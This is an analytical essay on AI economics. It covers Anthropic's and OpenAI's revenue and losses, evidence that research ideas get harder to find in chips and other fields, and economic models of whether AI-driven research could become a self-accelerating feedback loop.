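The same formula shows why powerful AI can have little effect for years. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

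These numbers would make sense if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then make the whole release 1.3 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.56 times as fast. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding. But it illustrates how much design, review, testing and decisions about what to build can limit the gain.

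The missing downloads point to users' time and attention as another limit, since neither grows with the supply of software. Extra releases may be worth less than earlier ones even if AI does all the work of making them.

People also have to check what agents do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Until that changes, many jobs will still need a human, and the large gains at the bottom of the table will not be achievable. The weak links are therefore a reason to doubt that AI's economic value is high today, and to expect it to rise steeply if AI ever removes them.

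Valuing AI's work at a fixed hourly wage, the simplification West found implausible, would also rule out value rising faster than task length. An agent that can do tasks twice as long could then never justify more than twice the compute.

The assumption is too generous in one respect, because two one-hour tasks replace the same wages as one two-hour task. A longer horizon then adds value only if the work cannot be split, or if splitting and checking it takes up people's time. But the assumption is also too strict, because a new drug can be worth more than the wages of the chemists who found it. AI that makes discoveries people would not have made could therefore be worth far more than the labour it replaces.

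### Do the companies that use AI profit from it?

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, from August of that year, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. If value were rising much faster than capability, one would expect that share to have grown.

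The survey question counts a company whose profits rose by 1% the same as one whose profits rose by 20%. Gains may therefore be growing among the 37% of companies that reported them, which would fit the ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers. Competition may also force companies that adopt the same tools to pass their savings on to customers. For both reasons, a flat share does not show that AI's value is flat. It suggests that many companies are paying for AI before they can point to a return, and such spending is easy to cut.

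Individuals have taken up AI faster than these business results suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Over half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### How firm the revenue figures are

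Anthropic's figures became much more reliable in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its public share sale. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure from an amended prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and unnamed sources. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts for 2025. OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the later ones come from World Journal's *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

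| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | Leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | A person familiar with the matter |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion | People familiar with an investor meeting |
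| OpenAI, annualised, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | A report in a minor outlet |

The $13.1 billion is consistent with Friar's figure of over $20 billion for the same year, which is annualized revenue at the end of 2025. A company whose annualized revenue grows steadily from $6 billion to $20 billion over a year takes in about $12 billion in that year.

The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price, as You and Bye explain. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it has less effect on growth rates unless the share of sales through cloud platforms changes.

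The November figure deserves the most caution. If it is right, two months without growth, in a quarter nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections, would be a sharp change for a company whose revenue had just risen by almost half in one quarter. You and Bye had suggested that growth might be slowing within 2026, and they judge AI's trajectory by whether the revenue curve eventually bends. Two flat months are too short a period to settle that.

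### Social value, revenue and profit

Altman draws a conclusion about investment from his third observation, which is about value to society. But a developer's return can fall while the value to society stays the same. Suppose an agent does $1,000 worth of work for a customer, costs $40 to run and sells for $100. Society gains $960, of which the customer keeps $900 and the developer keeps $60 towards its training costs. If a rival then forces the price down to $50, society still gains $960, but the developer's revenue halves and the amount it keeps falls to $10.

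So value to society could be super-exponential while developers struggle to pay for the next model. Altman compares AI to the transistor. He says the transistor's benefits were very widely distributed and that people don't think much about transistor companies. If AI follows that pattern, the public would benefit greatly, but investors might not.

Much of the value already goes to people who pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI has started showing advertisements, which may earn some money from the rest.

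Competition also makes revenue depend on how a model compares with its rivals, not only on how capable it is. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI recovered with new models and what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and he expects growth to pick up again. If developers with small budgets eventually catch up with those with large ones, as some models of scaling predict, the pressure to cut prices will increase.

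Profit is the weakest of the three measures so far. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although it shrank as a share of revenue. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million, or 4% of revenue, in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

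According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and its compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high. This implies an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute spending of about 1.8, which is the best evidence in Altman's favour. But a company that has only recently begun to sell its products will always score well on this measure, because its revenue starts from a low base. In 2023 Anthropic's revenue was less than a tenth of its spending on compute.

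Revenue may no longer be catching up with costs. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 58% in the third quarter, so these costs had begun to grow slightly faster than revenue. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $105 billion a year. To keep these costs at 58% of revenue, the company's revenue would need to average about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Three more quarters of 47% growth would bring it to that level, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth could decline.

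## Rising research effort behind steady growth in other technologies

Economists have found that computer chips, farming and medicine, like AI, have needed fast-growing inputs to keep a steady pace, although the input they measure is research effort instead of compute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Defenders of scaling can point out that rising inputs sustained exponential growth in chip density for half a century. Critics can reply that chip research grew by only about 7% a year, far more slowly than AI's inputs.

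### How economists measure research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. If growth of 10% a year once took 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

To measure effort, the four economists divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with a university degree. In their 2017 working paper, the source of the detailed figures below, they call the result the "effective" number of researchers, meaning the number that the money could have hired. Dividing by a wage corrects for pay rises, which increase R&D spending even when the number of researchers stays the same. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

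For chips, the economists combined the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. They treated output growth as a constant 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. β, in the last column of the table, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Technology | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
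| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

The size of the fall depends on which research counts. For chips it ranges from 8-fold, when each firm's R&D is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, to about 350-fold for Intel alone. The crop figures count only research on seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall for corn to 12-fold, and for cotton it turns a fall of almost 4-fold into a rise.

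For medicine, the economists measured output in years of life saved instead of percentage gains, because US life expectancy has grown linearly since 1950, by 1.8 years per decade. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder.

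### Why steady growth needs growing effort

The economists explain these results with a model that the economist Charles Jones, one of the four, introduced in 1995. Whitfill and his co-authors used the same model for AI, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. Let A be the level of the technology and S the number of researchers. Then

(dA/dt)/A = α·A^(−β)·S,

where α is a constant. The consequences follow in four steps:

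1. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by S, which equals α·A^(−β). If β is above zero, it falls as the technology improves.
2. The growth rate stays constant only if S rises as fast as A^β.
3. The growth rate of the technology therefore equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β.
4. If S stops growing when the technology is growing at rate g, the growth rate t years later is g/(1 + β·g·t).

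Step 3 explains why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have the smallest β in the table. Productivity fell quickly because research effort and density both grew quickly, not because ideas about chips were unusually hard to find. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that chips have so many uses that the extra research was worth its rising cost.

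Step 4 shows how much the extra research contributed. With β at 0.2 and research effort frozen at its 1971 level, transistor density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, and its doubling time would have gradually lengthened from two years to eight. Effort actually grew 18-fold, and density grew 35% a year for 43 years, an increase of about 3.4 million times.

### Deflators, cases and the meaning of an idea

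One dispute is about the wage used to convert spending into researchers. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate pay would then understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality, and the calculation would overstate the growth in research effort. The economists repeated their calculations with output per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results. The objection also can't explain the chip result, because wage growth would have to be wrong by almost seven percentage points a year for 43 years.

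A larger concern is that some researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas even if ideas are no harder to find. As an extreme adjustment, the economists suggest halving the growth rate of effort. The 18-fold rise for chips would then become about 4-fold, so effort would still be far from constant.

The cases may also be unrepresentative, because the economists picked technologies whose inputs and outputs they could measure well. So they also examined publicly traded US firms, and found that research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. That sample has its own bias, since it includes only firms that report R&D and, in the main analysis, only decades in which a firm's output grew.

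Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and his co-authors infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Bloom's team also chooses β separately for each case to match the data, so the model fits whatever happened. Fort and her co-authors instead used patents to measure ideas directly for all US firms with employees from 1977 onwards, and examined how patents relate to growth.

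They found that:

- patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017 across all firms, though they fell among publicly traded ones;
- a 1% rise in a firm's R&D went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end;
- the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken;
- the part of growth that patents and other measured factors did not explain was lower after 2002.

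Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to R&D rose sharply in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018.

The patent evidence contradicts Bloom and his co-authors if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, which is how they define an idea. More patents per dollar would then mean that ideas have not become harder to find. But if each patent adds a fixed amount to a growing stock of knowledge, patents per researcher could rise while the stock's growth rate per researcher fell. Fort and her co-authors also note that patents cover only some ideas and that their own estimates do not establish causes.

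The objection is strongest for the US economy as a whole, where much besides research affects growth. It is much weaker for chips, because transistor density measures the technology directly. The chip result is also the most relevant to AI, since developers also judge AI by technical performance.

### Comparing chips with AI

The chip industry shows that a technology can depend on rising inputs and still improve exponentially for decades. AI's need for ever more input is therefore not enough to show that its progress must stop soon, just as the same need would not have been enough to show this for chips in 1975. The more relevant questions are how fast the input has to grow and how long anyone can pay for that growth.

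| Input | Multiplied each year by | Time for an 18-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| All US research | 1.04 | 67 years |
| Drug research | 1.06 | 48 years |
| Chip research | 1.07 | 43 years |
| Corn seed research | 1.08 | 37 years |
| Capital spending by four cloud companies, planned for 2026 | 1.77 | 5 years |
| Staff of leading AI developers | 2.4 | 3.3 years |
| Cost of training frontier language models | 3.5 | 2.3 years |
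| Compute for training frontier language models | 5 | 1.8 years |

Over the 43 years, chip research grew a little under three times as much as all US research would have grown at its long-run average rate. Society can shift that much effort towards one industry over two generations. If AI capital spending grew by 77% a year for 43 years, it would rise 46-billion-fold. The history of chips therefore supports the defenders' claim that rising inputs can sustain progress, but not the idea that inputs can keep rising at AI's present pace.

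The rows do not all measure the same kind of input. The chip figure covers research and adjusts for wages, while the capital spending figure is in current dollars and includes data centres that serve customers. Staff numbers are the closest match to the chip figure, although they include people who do no research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses estimates that staff have grown 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories. Even by this measure, AI's input has grown far faster than chip research has over any long period.

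The comparison also depends on the scale for the output. The number of transistors has risen exponentially, as have time horizons in minutes. The logarithm of the transistor count has risen linearly, like the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Research productivity also depends on the scale used to measure it. A chip researcher in 2014 achieved an eighteenth as much as one in 1971 in percentage terms, but about 190,000 times as much in transistors added per chip, because each percentage point now represented millions of times more transistors. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

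The ratio of the two growth rates is more useful for forecasting. Each doubling of chip research went with about five doublings of transistor density, while AI time horizons have doubled only about once for each doubling of OpenAI's compute. If a doubling of task length is worth roughly as much as a doubling of density, AI has needed much more growth in inputs for the same gain.

### Returns to research within AI

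Compute is mostly used to build and run models, so the closest counterpart to chip research is the search for better algorithms. Several groups have estimated how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the refit of the Chinchilla law, worked with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho to estimate this for computer chess. The next table gives their result and others that Tadepalli collected. It also gives ratios for the older technologies, calculated as 1/β.

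| Field | Doublings of output per doubling of effort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | – |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Whole US economy | 0.3 | – |
| Corn yields | 0.14 | – |

Returns to research appear to diminish more steeply in AI than in chips, but much less steeply than in the economy as a whole. The AI estimates are less certain than the chip figure because they rest on disputed rates of algorithmic progress and rough measures of effort. They may also be too high if some of the gains attributed to researchers came from larger experiments. The two contributions are hard to separate because research staff and experimental compute grew together.

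A ratio of 1 has special importance if AI systems themselves do the research.

### When research can supply its own researchers

The chip industry had to hire more engineers because better chips do not create them. Over a much longer period, technology did help increase the number of people who could improve it, because better farming and medicine supported a larger population, which had more ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought essay, cites a study by the economist Michael Kremer finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. AI could produce the same feedback much faster, since a developer can run more copies of a model whenever each copy becomes cheaper.

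The essay sets out the usual way to add this loop to Jones's model:

1. Allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers L to a power λ, which is at most 1: dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where δ is a constant.
2. Suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency: L = C·A.
3. Substituting gives dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).
4. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β) when compute is fixed.

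If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, even without more compute or people. Economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows, and if they are equal, it continues at a constant rate.

The condition is the same as a ratio above 1 in the last table. At the estimate for language models, doubling the cumulative research effort makes each unit of compute do 3.7 times as much research, which is more than enough for the next doubling. At the estimate for chess, each unit does only 1.8 times as much, which is not enough. An acceleration is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, in the sense that Bloom and his co-authors mean, as long as they get harder to find more slowly than the supply of researchers grows.

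Even when the condition holds, capability need not grow towards infinity by a particular date, though many versions of the model predict that it will. The essay shows that such growth is possible only if the time for one turn of the loop, in which one AI system produces its successor, approaches zero. If the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of turns fit into a year. If every turn takes six months, only two fit, however large the improvement each time. Training runs that last months would therefore limit an acceleration until developers found a way to shorten them.

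### How much research AI does now

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which no developer claims. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor. It also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and some lines of code contribute more to progress than others.

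In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. To calculate this, Anthropic divided its work into 378 types of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, and Tadepalli notes that the company did not publish the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result.

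A share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and staff did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other 74% could add to this, but the index does not measure by how much.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

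These figures are evidence that AI has started to add to research effort, but they don't show whether it adds enough to replace the growth in staff and compute. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the company's other inputs were growing rapidly over the same period.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

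*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight other economists in September 2026, gives a condition for self-accelerating progress that also works when AI does only part of the research. The strength of the feedback loop is how much a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, multiplied by how much a 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if this product is greater than β.

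The economists then estimated that the second link would be strong enough only if each extra point on Epoch's capability index raised research productivity at AI developers by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

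The index gains about 14 points a year, so 9% per point compounds to 3.3-fold a year and 15% to about 7-fold. Even a 3.3-fold yearly gain in research productivity would be remarkable, and engineers' reports are weak evidence for it because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

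The loop could also strengthen and then weaken. AI might take over every part of research except choosing good questions, so progress would depend on the people who choose them. Researchers might run short of compute for experiments or data for training. AI could also improve more at developing algorithms than at other work, which would speed up progress within AI companies without speeding up its effects on the economy.

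In October 2026 Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, split the feedback in a different way. He objects that Jones's model treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on the first GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and AI has to improve in two respects:

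- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, the tasks left to people hold everything else up.
- **Efficiency** is how much of that work each unit of compute does. If it rises too slowly, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow enough.

Each has a return like the ones in the earlier table, and an acceleration requires both returns to be above 1.

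Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of its yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and task lengths. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which gives a return of 3.45.

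He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. No acceleration occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

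The capability estimate is probably too favourable. It assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but METR's horizons describe tidy software tasks on which the AI fails half the time. Correcting for this may not change the outcome, since 3.45 is well above the threshold.

The efficiency estimate has almost no margin for error, and it leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. If this compute has grown fourfold a year and matters as much to research as staff do, research inputs have grown about threefold a year, and the return drops from 1.07 to about 0.8. AI systems could replace only the staff half of those inputs, so the loop would be weaker still. Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute could be one of the biggest obstacles and that his model describes only what AI labour can contribute.

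A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress could still soften the effect of a slowdown in scaling. At a return of exactly 1, AIs doing the research would keep algorithmic efficiency growing at a constant rate even if staff and compute stopped growing. With efficiency still tripling every year, overall progress would continue at 44% of its present pace instead of falling towards zero. AI would have to do essentially all of the research, with enough chips to run both the AIs and their experiments.
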